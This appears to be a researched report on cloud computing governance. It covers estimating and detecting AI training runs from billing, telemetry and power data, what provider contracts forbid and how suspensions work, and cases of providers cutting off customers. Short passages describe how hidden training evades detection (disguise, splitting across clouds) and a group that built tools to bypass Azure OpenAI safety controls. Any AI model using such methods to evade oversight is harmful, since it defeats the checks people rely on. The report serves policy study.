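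Newer chips offer better protection. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), the H100 encrypted neither its memory nor the direct links between chips, so when a large model ran on several chips, data passing between them had to take a slower route to stay secret. Nvidia's later Blackwell chips encrypt those links, but sources disagree about whether they also encrypt their memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* and the Blackwell benchmark describe the memory as encrypted, while *CloakLM* describes it as unencrypted but closed to unauthorised software, which would give less protection against someone with physical access to the chip.

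In 2025 only Azure and Google Cloud offered H100s with confidential computing for regular use. Lost speed may no longer be much of an obstacle, since models in the Blackwell benchmark could run almost as fast with the protection as without it.

Confidential computing might also let a provider learn more with the customer's agreement. Heim and colleagues suggested in 2024 that a developer could prove it had run a particular safety test without showing anyone its code or model. At that time, nobody had fully validated these methods in commercial use.

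Even when a customer encrypts its work, the provider can see how many chips the customer uses and for how many hours, and it can learn a surprising amount from those two figures.

### Estimating training from a bill

Providers charge for chips by the hour, and chip-hours can be converted into a total number of operations, as Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, point out. The formula is:

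training compute = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × share of peak achieved × seconds

The result is in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Suppose a customer rents 10,000 H100 chips for 60 days, which is 14.4 million chip-hours or 5,184,000 seconds on each chip. An H100 can do at most 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. In practice, chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another, so assume they achieve 40% of that speed:

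10,000 × (989 × 10¹²) × 0.4 × 5,184,000 ≈ 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Assuming 100% of peak speed, the provider calculates that the customer could have done at most about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A US executive order in force from October 2023 to January 2025 required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. At 16-bit precision, this customer could not have reached that threshold on these machines, and the provider can establish this without seeing any of the customer's data.

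Lower precision weakens the conclusion. A chip can usually do about twice as many operations per second when each number has half as many bits. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) lists a peak for Nvidia's older A100 of 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 624 trillion at 8 bits. The H100's peak also doubles. The executive order counted an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one.

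| Share of peak achieved | 16-bit operations | 8-bit operations |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 4.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 100% | 5.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.03 × 10²⁶ |

The last figure is just above the threshold, so the provider cannot rule out a reportable run by arithmetic alone. But to reach it, the customer would have had to keep 10,000 chips above 97% of their peak speed for 60 days, a much higher rate than in real training runs.

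A provider can use the same formula to decide which customers to examine more closely. At 16-bit precision and 40% of peak throughput, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 49,000 H100s for 60 days. Heim and colleagues expect any one provider to have few customers with that much capacity, so it could ignore nearly all the others.

The bill gives an upper limit on how much computing the customer did on those chips, but the billed time may include training several small models, answering users' questions or leaving machines idle. Electricity use would be a poor substitute for the bill, because Kimpson and colleagues found that power draw alone gives only a loose limit on the possible amount of computing.

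### Telling training from other work

A provider can look at patterns of use for signs of what its chips were doing. Heim and colleagues expect a large training run to keep tens of thousands of chips steadily busy, with regular exchanges among them and little traffic to the outside internet. By contrast, a service that answers users' questions has to exchange data with them constantly.

Studies in 2022 classified AI workloads with about 95% accuracy. Heim and colleagues doubted that this accuracy would hold on commercial clouds, because researchers had mostly run the workloads themselves on a few types of hardware. They also thought even a 5% error rate might be too high if a mistake meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

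The more recent *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) covers more hardware. Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip, taking nine built-in readings, such as power draw, temperature and memory use, once a second. They needed no access to code or data. Their classifier, a set of 400 decision trees, told training from other work with 98.2% accuracy, and was at least 99% accurate on each chip model it had not seen before. Training leaves a physical trace because it involves working backwards through the model's calculations to adjust its parameters, so it takes about three times as much computation as inference for the same amount of text.

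The classifier mistook other work for training 3.06% of the time, which would be a problem if a provider used it on every customer. If ten of a provider's 1,000 customers were training models, the classifier would probably catch all ten, but it would also flag about 30 of the other 990, so three out of four flags would be wrong. Checking only customers with enough chips for a large run would remove most of these false alarms. The experiments used no more than eight chips at a time, and accuracy fell when the researchers disguised training as something else.

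Other researchers have tried to identify training from electricity use alone. Their methods are meant for an outside inspector who doesn't trust the company running the machines, but they also suggest that a provider needs to measure very little. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and took ten million readings a second. From 930 five-second recordings, they separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. They tested the method on language models the classifier had not been trained on, but the models were all fairly small and ran on the same chip.

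A much slower meter might be enough for a whole data centre. In large training runs, the chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second, so the building's power draw rises and falls in a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method that follows this rhythm even as it speeds up or slows down. In tests on simulated data, the method detected at least 96% of training runs with a 1% false-alarm rate, from only two power readings a second. If this works in practice, even a landlord that supplies only the building and power could tell when its tenant is training a model, though other equipment with a similar rhythm could trigger false alarms.

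### Limits of one provider's view

A provider can measure only the work on its own machines. If a customer spreads a training run over several clouds, each provider sees a smaller job, and *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) concludes that detecting the split would be hard unless the providers shared information. Anthropic, for example, rents from several clouds for ordinary commercial reasons, so no single provider can use its own billing records to put an upper limit on what Anthropic could have trained.

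Training over long distances is also becoming easier as developers find methods that need less communication between machines. Start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). If such methods keep improving, large training runs could, within a decade, become much harder to detect. The paper also describes Mueller's more sceptical view that AI computing is ordinary distributed computing, and that governing it would require unrealistic control over computing infrastructure in general.

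Training runs are also harder to identify now that developers are using more of their chips to run models. A bill for 50,000 chips might once have suggested a large training run, but today it could just as easily come from a popular chatbot. Some training also looks like ordinary use, because in reinforcement learning, a common training method, a model produces many answers and learns from the ones that score well. Heim and colleagues suggest asking large customers to declare what they are doing, comparing the declaration with their pattern of use, and investigating any mismatch.

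## What do cloud contracts forbid, and how are the terms enforced?

The standard contracts of AWS, Microsoft and Google forbid few kinds of AI work outright, but they give the provider grounds to act when it notices something troubling on its machines. The provider can stop a customer's service within days, sometimes at once, and the customer bears most of the resulting losses. The largest customers negotiate their own contracts and can sometimes get these powers removed.

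### Rules for every customer

The AWS (2021) acceptable use policy, unchanged since July 2021, forbids six uses: illegal or fraudulent activity, violating other people's rights, encouraging violence or terrorism, promoting child sexual abuse, breaking into or disrupting computer systems, and sending spam. Google Cloud's longer list forbids similar uses and adds others, such as sexual images made without consent and attempts to evade filters. Google also applies its list to AI agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out tasks. Microsoft's general policy is much the same.

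These lists don't mention training powerful models. A developer that obeyed the law could train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP on rented AWS chips without breaking any of the six rules. Neither AWS's policy nor Google's requires a developer to test a model for dangerous abilities or to report a large training run.

Providers sometimes restrict a whole type of computing. AWS (2026) forbids customers from mining cryptocurrency, and Google Cloud allows it only with written permission, although mining is legal in many countries. A provider could add a similar rule for large training runs to the same contract.

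The general rules are also broad enough to cover AI work they don't mention. For instance, training a model on pirated books might violate the authors' rights. AWS would not have to wait for a court to decide, because its terms let it act when it "reasonably" believes that a customer's content infringes someone's rights.

### Rules for ready-made AI

Customers who use a provider's AI services must follow stricter rules. AWS (2025) prohibits seven uses in its Responsible AI Policy, including intentional disinformation, unlawful tracking of people, and deliberately bypassing a model's safety filters. Customers also may not use the services to perform a lethal function in a weapon without human authorisation or control. Google's standard terms are stricter here, forbidding any use that could reasonably be expected to lead to death or injury, such as weaponry.

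AWS sets further conditions for "consequential decisions", such as those about hiring, loans, housing or medical treatment. If the online shop used a model to screen job applicants, it would have to assess the risks, test the system and arrange suitable human oversight. AWS can also ask the shop to explain how it intends to use the model. Microsoft's code of conduct for its AI services similarly requires human oversight of decisions with serious consequences for people.

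These rules cover only the AI services that AWS supplies, including other companies' models on Bedrock. A developer that trains its own model on ordinary rented servers is subject only to the general rules, even though its model could do far more harm than the shop's help window.

Some contract terms on AI protect the provider's business. AWS bars customers from using its AI services to generate content for the express purpose of training another model, except where a service permits it. AWS in turn promises not to use a customer's content, or data about that customer's usage, to compete with the customer's products.

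Providers have also used their contracts to limit police use of facial recognition. In 2020 Amazon announced a one-year moratorium on police use of the face-comparison feature in Rekognition, its image analysis service, and later extended it indefinitely. The AWS terms of May 2026 still bar police departments from using the feature in criminal investigations, except to find missing people. Other law enforcement agencies must publicly disclose any use of the feature, and a trained person must examine the evidence before the agency takes action that could affect someone's civil liberties.

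Microsoft added a similar ban to the code of conduct for its Azure OpenAI service in May 2024. The code prohibited facial recognition by or for US police departments. It also prohibited police anywhere in the world from using the service for real-time facial recognition on mobile cameras, such as body cameras, to identify people in uncontrolled settings. Both companies' rules apply only to particular products. AWS's general policy, for example, does not stop a police department from running another company's face-matching software on a rented server.

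### Bound by two companies

A deployer on a managed model platform must follow the rules of both the cloud provider and the model's developer. When the online shop uses Claude on Bedrock, it accepts Anthropic's terms as well as AWS's. Each developer on Bedrock has its own acceptable use policy, and AWS may check prompts and outputs for violations of its own rules or the developer's. The shop could therefore lose access to Claude for breaking one of Anthropic's rules, even if it follows all of AWS's.

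AWS also treats what a customer's users do as the customer's own actions, and requires the customer to suspend a user's access immediately when it learns that the user has caused a violation. If someone used the help window to write phishing emails, the shop could be in breach of its contract.

Anthropic's data-retention requirement for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 showed how a model developer's terms can disrupt a customer's arrangement with the cloud provider. According to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026), AWS released the required data-sharing setting in the same minute as the model, without warning customers' security teams. One user with health data pointed out that US law requires a contract for handling patient records, and that their organisation had one with AWS but not with Anthropic. Three days after the launch, Anthropic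 asked AWS to withdraw Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5 from all users, citing a US government export-control directive.

In a separate service, Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic processes the customer's data outside AWS under its own terms, while AWS handles the billing. AWS can still discontinue the service at any time, with advance notice only "where practicable".

### Suspension, refunds and damages

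The table compares the main powers in the standard terms of AWS and Google Cloud. The AWS entries come from its Service Terms and from the Customer Agreement that AWS (2026) updated in June.

| Term | AWS | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Time to correct a violation before suspension | Two business days to remove prohibited content; none for a security risk, possible legal liability or a serious breach | 24 hours; none if Google needs to protect its services, comply with the law or stop certain forbidden uses |
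| Notice to end the contract without giving a reason | 30 days | 30 days |
| Immediate termination for legal reasons | To comply with the law or a government request | If Google reasonably believes that continuing would break the law |
| Fees | Customer may owe fees for the period of suspension | Customer generally cannot cancel fees |
| Limit on most damages | Fees paid for the service in the previous 12 months | Fees paid for the service in the previous 12 months |
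| When changed terms take effect | As soon as AWS posts them, or on the date given in an email | Usually 30 days after posting, if the change is material |

AWS can suspend a customer if it reasonably decides that the customer's use "could" expose AWS or anyone else to liability. This standard is easy to meet for AI because courts are still deciding who is liable for what a model produces. The agreement also allows suspension for any material breach. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms, found that clause still in place in the August 2026 version.

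The difference between Google's and AWS's terms on governments could matter in a political dispute. Google can stop a service under these terms only if it believes that continuing would break the law. AWS can end the contract immediately to comply with "requests of governmental entities", so it could drop a customer at an official's request without a court order or a law requiring it to. The contract doesn't oblige AWS to agree to such a request.

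Recent versions of Microsoft's standard customer agreement have been somewhat less strict. They require 60 days' notice to end the agreement without a reason, and Microsoft agrees to warn customers before a suspension when reasonable.

A customer that loses service may also lose access to its data. If AWS ends the contract without giving a reason, it leaves the customer's content in place for 30 days and lets the customer retrieve it after paying any outstanding bills. AWS doesn't promise this when it ends the contract for a violation or at a government's request. A developer that kept its only copy of a model's parameters on AWS could therefore lose the model.

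Damages are unlikely to make up for a mistaken suspension. Suppose the online shop pays AWS $60,000 a year for Bedrock and loses $200,000 of sales when AWS wrongly suspends it for a week. Both AWS and Google exclude lost revenue from the damages a customer can claim, so under the standard terms the shop would recover none of the $200,000. It could recover other losses only if the contract allowed them, up to $60,000 in total. Local law can override these limits in some cases.

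AWS also gives no service credits for any period of suspension. These credits are the small refunds it gives for unplanned outages. Google added a "No Refunds" section to its terms in October 2025, according to Google Cloud's change log.

Neither company's suspension clause lets the customer appeal to anyone outside the company. Google promises to explain the basis for some immediate suspensions if the customer asks and the law allows it, and to lift them once the problem is resolved. Most customers who still want to challenge Google have to sue in Santa Clara County, California.

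### Changing the terms

A customer that accepts the standard terms also accepts future versions of them. AWS treats continued use of its services as agreement to the new text and makes customers responsible for checking the website for changes. However, it must generally warn customers 30 days before raising a price and 12 months before withdrawing an important feature they use, though it can act sooner in an emergency or to comply with the law.

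Google issued five new versions of its main terms between February and September 2026. Several made only minor changes, such as updating a product's name, but the September version gave Google more power to end contracts and suspend customers. According to ConductAtlas (2026), Google can now end a contract without giving the customer the usual 30 days to fix a serious breach if it reasonably decides that the breach can't be fixed. It can also suspend customers who pay by slower methods, such as bank transfer, if it thinks they may not pay.

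AWS repeatedly changed its terms on sharing data with Anthropic in 2026. ConductAtlas found that in September AWS removed a reference to its data-processing addendum from the clause on sending data to Anthropic for abuse detection, but kept the requirement for customers to opt in. AWS no longer passes this data to Anthropic, so a hospital or bank that had rewritten its privacy documents in June would have needed to revise them again within months.

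### From detection to court

On a managed model platform, enforcement often begins with the provider's automated checks. If they flag something suspicious, Google Cloud may store the customer's prompts for up to 30 days while it investigates, though customers can apply for an exemption. AWS may immediately block a Bedrock request if it detects apparent child sexual abuse material in an image, and may report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a US clearing house for such reports.

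Filters also catch legitimate work. AWS acknowledges that the filters can't tell malicious intent from a real professional need, such as when police analysts study threats or health workers process notes about a patient in crisis.

Providers don't normally read customers' work on rented servers, so they depend more on complaints there. AWS has a process for reporting abuse, and Google requires customers whose main business is hosting other people's content to give the public a way to report violations. Journalists can also prompt a review, as they did before Microsoft withdrew services from an Israeli military unit in 2025.

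The provider then investigates the possible violation. Google reserves the right to review a customer's applications and data during an investigation, which is an important exception to the usual privacy of rented servers. AWS may ask the customer for information, and considers whether the customer has policies and procedures for preventing abuse. On Bedrock, it emails these questions to the address on the account and may suspend a customer that doesn't reply, so a small deployer could lose access to its model if nobody checks that inbox.

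If the provider finds a violation, it can give the customer a chance to correct it, and it can also restrict only part of the service. AWS can suspend access to a single model, and Google's definition of suspension includes limiting use of a service as well as switching it off. A provider could therefore slow down a customer it suspected of abuse while it completed its review, without stopping the customer's entire business.

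When a cloud provider fully suspends a hosting company, it can also take that company's customers offline, even if they have no contract with the provider and none of them has broken a rule. In 2026 Google Cloud suspended Railway, a company that hosts other businesses' applications, in what Railway called a mistake. Under Google's terms, a hosting company's customers have no direct claim. The hosting company can ask Google for an explanation but, under the standard contract, cannot recover the business it lost.

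The next step is to terminate the account, but this has little effect on people who are using someone else's. In December 2024 Microsoft sued a group that it accused of stealing customers' login keys for the Azure OpenAI service. According to Microsoft, the group collected keys that customers had exposed on public websites, built software to bypass the safety controls, and sold access along with instructions for making harmful images. Closing the affected accounts would have punished the customers.

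Microsoft filed the case in a federal court in Virginia, and the court allowed it to seize a website central to the operation. In February 2025 Microsoft named four alleged developers of the tools, who lived in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It said users had made sexual images of celebrities and others without their consent. The seizure could disrupt the service quickly, but a US court has much less power over defendants who live abroad.

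AWS's standard terms make customers responsible for everything done through their accounts, whether or not they authorised it, unless AWS caused the intrusion by breaking the agreement. Under terms like these, a deployer that leaked its key could be billed for a thief's usage and also receive a suspension notice.

### How large customers bargain the power away

Google's public terms don't apply to customers that have signed a separate agreement for the same services. A large customer can negotiate longer notice, higher damages or limits on suspension in such an agreement. Anthropic's large commitments to Amazon and Google involve separately negotiated contracts, so the 30-day exit in the public terms is a poor guide to how easily either provider could drop Anthropic.

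The best-known example of a customer reportedly limiting these powers is Nimbus, a cloud contract worth about $1.2 billion that Israel's government awarded to Google and Amazon in 2021. In October 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported, based partly on leaked Israeli government documents, that the contract bars both companies from suspending or restricting Israel's access, even if a company changes its policies or decides that Israel has violated its terms of service. They also reported that Israel could use any service for any purpose its own law permitted, as long as it did not infringe copyright or resell the technology.

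The investigation also described a secret signal. If a foreign court made one of the companies hand over Israeli data and forbade it to tell Israel, the company would reportedly pay Israel a sum in shekels based on the telephone code of the country involved. A payment of 1,000 shekels would indicate the United States, whose code is +1.

Google said it was wrong to suggest that it would evade its legal obligations to the US government, and that its terms of service and acceptable use policy governed Nimbus. Amazon said it had no process for getting around its duty of confidentiality when it received a binding order. Google's reply does not establish whether it could act on a violation of its policies, because a contract can incorporate an acceptable use policy and still remove the provider's right to suspend the customer for breaking it.

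If the reports are accurate, the Israeli government got Google and Amazon to give up most of the leverage they have over ordinary customers. It could do this because it had a large contract to offer and could play rival bidders against one another. The online shop has neither advantage, so it has to accept the terms on the website.

### What the public record shows

There is very little public information about how often providers enforce these rules against AI customers. In a passage about responsible machine learning, Amazon told shareholders in 2022 that AWS had turned down customers whose proposed uses would violate its acceptable use policy, but it did not say how many. Amazon, Microsoft and Google publish counts of government demands for customer data, but those counts don't measure how often they suspend customers.

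The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services, including cloud storage, to report each year on the content they restrict, though the smallest services are exempt. The reports don't have to separate prohibited AI uses from other violations, and they don't cover customers that a provider turned away before signing a contract.

Without better figures, outsiders can't tell how many suspensions are mistakes, how many are later reversed, how often a government request was behind a decision, or whether providers are more patient with a developer worth billions than with a small deployer. The published cases are a poor sample, because a wrongly suspended company has a reason to complain in public, while a fraudster who loses an account usually has a reason to keep quiet.

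## What happened when infrastructure companies cut customers off?

Since 2010, cloud and internet companies have stopped serving some customers because of who they were or what they did. None of the customers in the nine cases below was an AI developer, although one reportedly used AI services in a surveillance programme. The company was Amazon or Microsoft in six of the cases and Cloudflare in the other three. Cloudflare stands between a website and its visitors and filters out denial-of-service attacks, which flood a site with traffic to knock it offline. Without such protection, a site with many enemies may not stay online for long, even if its host is willing to keep it.

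### The cases side by side

The "time until back" runs from the cut-off until the customer had a working service again, from the same company or another.

| Customer (company, date) | Trigger | Who pressed for it | Notice | Time until back | Legal outcome | Effect on the activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiLeaks (Amazon, December 2010) | Leaked US State Department documents | A US senator; Amazon denied that a government inquiry was the reason | Unclear | Same day | No ruling | Publication continued |
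| Daily Stormer (Cloudflare, August 2017) | Far-right rally in Virginia | Public outcry | Little or none | Soon after | No ruling | Site moved |
| 8chan (Cloudflare, August 2019) | Mass shooting in Texas | Public outcry | Little or none | Soon after, later as 8kun | No ruling | Site moved |
| Kiwi Farms (Cloudflare, September 2022) | Harassment of a Canadian activist | Online campaign | None, according to the operator | On and off for eight weeks | No ruling | Activity fell by about half |
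| Parler (Amazon, January 2021) | Violent posts and the Capitol riot | Amazon cited reports it had received | One to two days | About six weeks | Court refused an injunction | Users turned to similar sites |
| NSO Group (Amazon, 2021) | Evidence of spyware on Amazon's servers | Amnesty International | Unclear | It already used other hosts | No ruling | New spyware attacks in 2022 |
| Prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (Microsoft, 2025) | US sanctions | US government | Disputed | Moved to a Swiss email service | No ruling | Court kept working and began to replace Microsoft software |
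| Nayara Energy (Microsoft, July 2025) | EU sanctions | No one publicly | None, according to Nayara | Two to eight days | Nayara withdrew its petition | Staff lost email and data |
| Israel's Unit 8200 (Microsoft, September 2025) | Press report of mass surveillance | Journalists, employees and investors | About a week | Reportedly moved its data beforehand | No ruling | Unknown |

Parler and Nayara both went to court, and neither obtained an order restoring its service. Only Parler's case led to a reasoned decision.

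### Why Parler lost in court

Parler, a social network popular with American conservatives, had run on AWS since 2018. Around the presidential election of November 2020, AWS began receiving reports that Parler was failing to remove posts that encouraged violence. On 6 January 2021, supporters of Donald Trump attacked the US Capitol. Three days later, AWS told Parler by email that it would suspend all services just before midnight on 10 January. Parler went offline that night and sued AWS the next morning.

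Parler asked for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that would have made AWS host the site until the court decided the case. The US District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2021) requires a company seeking one to show that it will probably win, that it will probably suffer harm that a later judgment can't repair, that the balance of hardship favours it, and that the injunction would serve the public interest. Judge Barbara Rothstein refused the request on 21 January.

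The contract argument is the most useful one for other cloud customers. Parler cited a clause that gave either side 30 days to fix a serious breach before the other could end the agreement. But the next clause let AWS end the agreement immediately whenever it had the right to suspend the customer, which it had as soon as it determined that the customer was in breach. The 30 days therefore protected Parler only if AWS chose to wait. Parler also didn't deny that some posts broke the acceptable use policy, and it admitted to a backlog of 26,000 posts that potentially encouraged violence.

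When AWS cut off Parler, AWS's policy prohibited anything "otherwise objectionable", which could cover almost any post AWS disliked. AWS has since shortened its list of forbidden uses but still bans encouraging violence, so a company in Parler's position would probably do no better today.

Parler also accused AWS of breaking competition law by conspiring with Twitter, Parler's larger rival. It argued that AWS had punished Parler for posts that AWS tolerated on Twitter. AWS had signed a contract to host Twitter's main feed but wasn't yet hosting it, and Parler had no evidence that the two companies had discussed Parler. A third claim, that AWS had wrongfully interfered with Parler's business, failed mainly because AWS appeared to have used its rights under its contract with Parler.

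Parler said it faced extinction. The judge accepted that such harm might be irreparable but did not decide whether it was, and noted Parler's admission that money could compensate for much of it. By this reasoning, a court may refuse to restore a cloud customer's service because damages would be an adequate remedy, but the customer's contract may exclude lost revenue from those damages.

Citing the risk of further violence, the judge found that the public interest didn't favour forcing AWS to host violent posts two weeks after the riot. She also noted that the case didn't involve the constitutional right to free speech, which protects people from the government, not from private companies. A customer with nothing violent on its servers would have a better public interest argument. A customer that had broken no rule could also dispute the breach, which Parler never did. Railway said that Google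 Cloud suspended it even though it had broken no rule.

The court ruled before either side had to hand over internal documents, and it did not dismiss the lawsuit. But Parler needed servers long before it could have had a trial. In the meantime, it relied on a Russian-owned service for a bare-bones page (Rosenblatt, 2021, *Parler loses early legal battle to get its Trump-friendly social network back*).

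### A senator's call and two sets of sanctions

Amazon stopped hosting WikiLeaks only a few days after the site became a customer. WikiLeaks had moved to Amazon after denial-of-service attacks took down its machines in Sweden, according to CRN's *Amazon 'Ousts' WikiLeaks From Cloud Computing Service*. The office of Senator Joe Lieberman, who chaired the Senate's homeland security committee, contacted Amazon, and Amazon told his staff that it would drop the site. Lieberman said the decision should set the standard for other companies.

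Amazon denied that a government inquiry had prompted its decision. Its statement, reproduced in Boing Boing's *Amazon* (2010), said that WikiLeaks had broken several of its terms, for example by publishing material it didn't have the rights to. WikiLeaks accused Amazon of lying (*WikiLeaks accuses 'cowardly' Amazon of lying*, 2010). The timing makes it hard to believe that the senator's call had no effect, but WikiLeaks may also have been in breach. A provider with broad terms can nearly always find a violation if it has another reason to look for one.

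Amazon's cut-off had little effect on WikiLeaks. PBS NewsHour's *WikiLeaks Booted by Amazon, But Site Lives On* (2010) reported the same day that the site was still available. WikiLeaks announced that it would now spend its money employing people in Europe.

On 6 February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague. The sanctions forbid American companies to provide him with services, including technology services, and violators risk up to twenty years in prison. In May the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had blocked Khan's email account and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider.

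Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, denied that it had stopped or suspended services to the court. heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court* also quotes a spokesperson saying Microsoft had been in contact with the ICC throughout the process that led to "excluding the sanctioned official from Microsoft services". This doesn't contradict the Associated Press much, because Microsoft kept serving the court as an institution while the prosecutor lost his account. It is unclear who disconnected him, since Smith wouldn't discuss the circumstances and the ICC declined to comment.

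Microsoft's lawyers have reportedly concluded since then that the company only supplies a technical platform, so the customer decides which of its employees may use it. If American officials accept this reading, Microsoft could keep a sanctioned person's account open. This reading wouldn't help if the United States sanctioned the whole court, because every employee would then be barred from using Microsoft's services, instead of only eleven judges and prosecutors.

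The court continued its investigations, but staff spent time working out what to do if Microsoft withdrew all its services. According to *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC*, the court confirmed in October 2025 that it would replace Microsoft Office with OpenDesk, an open-source package from a German public company, though it still uses other Microsoft products. Losing one account was enough to make the court start looking for another supplier, but switching takes an organisation of its size years.

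Russian companies own most of Nayara Energy, which runs India's third-largest refinery. On 18 July 2025 the EU included Nayara in a new round of sanctions against Russia. Microsoft then cut off Nayara's email, Teams messaging and access to its own data. The Week's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025) reports Nayara's complaint that it had fully paid for its licences. Nayara turned to Rediff, an Indian company, for temporary email, but Rediff couldn't recover the old messages.

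Accounts differ on how long the outage lasted. Nayara said in a statement carried by Rediff (2025) that Microsoft stopped the services on Monday 28 July and restored them at 10 a.m. on Wednesday. Reuters' sources, quoted in Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff*, said the services stopped on Tuesday 22 July, which would mean the outage lasted eight days.

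Nayara argued in the Delhi High Court that Microsoft had no basis for the suspension in Indian law or in the companies' contract. The judge did not rule on that argument. Thyagarajan's *Nayara Energy withdraws plea against Microsoft after services restored* explains that Microsoft restored the service before the hearing, and the court let Nayara withdraw its petition and return if the problem recurred. Nayara overstated this outcome by describing it as a decision in its favour.

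The lawsuit may have sped up Microsoft's decision, but Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) also quotes Microsoft as saying it was discussing continued service with the EU. Nayara was still under the same sanctions when its email came back, so the outcome depended on how Microsoft read the rules, and it evidently found more than one reading acceptable. The refinery also cut its output at this time because it had run short of fuel storage and shipowners wanted to end their contracts, not because its staff had no email.

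### What Microsoft switched off for an Israeli military unit

In May 2025, after complaints from employees and the public, Microsoft (2025) said it had found no evidence that the Israeli defence ministry had broken Microsoft's terms or used the company's AI to harm people in Gaza. Microsoft had interviewed dozens of employees and hired an outside firm to help. It acknowledged it couldn't see what customers did with Microsoft software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds.

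On 6 August the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call published the much more specific allegation that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, was using Azure to store recordings of millions of phone calls by Palestinian civilians. Microsoft opened a second review nine days later and took action on 25 September.

In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith told employees that the investigators had not opened any of the customer's files and had worked from Microsoft's own business records, such as financial statements and internal emails. They found evidence that supported parts of the reporting, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Smith thanked the Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not get because of its privacy promises. The first review could use the same kind of records but didn't have the Guardian's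 leads, and it found nothing.

Microsoft's decision was narrower than some headlines suggested. It disabled particular subscriptions, including certain storage and AI services, but kept supplying the ministry with software, professional services, other Azure services and AI services such as translation. It also continued its cybersecurity work for Israel. The ministry had a chance to show that the disabled services had been within the rules, according to Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, though few small customers could expect that much consideration.

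The recordings had probably been moved by then. The Irish Examiner's *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, a reprint of the Guardian's report, says that the archive held up to 8,000 terabytes and that the unit seems to have moved it out of the Netherlands within days of the August article. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to move it to AWS. Amazon didn't respond to the newspaper's questions.

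At an illustrative price of five cents a gigabyte, moving that much data would cost $400,000, a trivial sum for a national intelligence agency. If AWS did take the data, Microsoft ended its own support for the surveillance, but the surveillance continued. AWS might also have been unable to cut off service as Microsoft did, because the Nimbus contract reportedly forbids it to suspend service to the Israeli government.

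Microsoft finished the inquiry in June 2026 and promised tighter internal controls, including a stricter review before it signs national security contracts and a channel for employees to report suspected misuse anonymously (Davies and Abraham, 2026, *Microsoft announces it will expand human rights governance and accountability measures*). A check before signing may achieve more than a suspension three or four years into a project, when the customer has already built its system and can take the data elsewhere.

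### How customers found new suppliers

Kiwi Farms, a forum known for harassing transgender people, disabled people and others, had the most trouble finding replacement providers. In August 2022, a member sent police a false report that Clara Sorrenti, a Canadian transgender activist, had committed murders. Police responded in force, and she and her family then received threats for weeks. On 22 August, she began an online campaign to get Cloudflare to drop the forum.

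Cloudflare at first refused to cut off the forum Kiwi Farms, then blocked it on 3 September, citing an "immediate threat to human life". Its chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote that the step was dangerous for an infrastructure company (quoted in Fortune, 2022). He also denied acting directly because of the campaign against the forum (SiliconANGLE, 2022). The forum's operator complained of getting only a vague suspension notice and no discussion (Initial Charge, 2022).

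*No Easy Way Out* (Vu, Hutchings and Anderson, 2023) reports that DDoS-Guard, a Russian competitor of Cloudflare, protected the forum for two days and then dropped it as well. A third protection company and the supplier of one of its web addresses dropped it on 15 September. The forum was completely offline from 19 to 26 September and again from 23 to 29 October, when several network operators refused to carry its traffic, including some of the roughly fifteen Tier-1 operators that form the backbone of the internet. The forum's operator eventually found a route through other networks, and the site stayed up.

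The same forum had lost a supplier a year earlier, in July 2021, when DreamHost ended the registration of its web address. DreamHost allowed 14 days to find another company, and users noticed no interruption. Between 2014 and 2019, hundreds of hosting companies had banned the forum with no visible effect on its activity. A single supplier's refusal mattered little as long as the forum had either time to switch or another supplier. In the autumn of 2022, so many companies left within a few weeks that for a while it had neither.

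The neo-Nazi site The Daily Stormer and the anonymous message board 8chan reappeared or relocated soon after Cloudflare and other companies dropped them. 8chan's successor, 8kun, got its protection from VanwaTech, a little-known company that later hosted Kiwi Farms too. One small firm willing to serve such customers undid much of the effect of the larger companies' decisions.

*No Calm in The Storm* (2021) identified 324 websites devoted to the QAnon conspiracy theory and found that VanwaTech hosted 11 of them. Cloudflare hosted 39, well after it had dropped the message board at the centre of the movement. These figures suggest that the large companies were reacting to notorious cases rather than applying a rule consistently.

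NSO Group, the Israeli maker of the Pegasus spyware, already had several hosts, so it didn't have to look for a new one when Amazon cut it off. The Wire reported that Amnesty International told Amazon in May 2021 that Pegasus was running through CloudFront, Amazon's network for delivering web content. When Amnesty published its findings in July, AWS said it had acted quickly to shut down the accounts involved. It wouldn't say whether it had raised the matter with NSO before, so outsiders can't check how quickly it acted.

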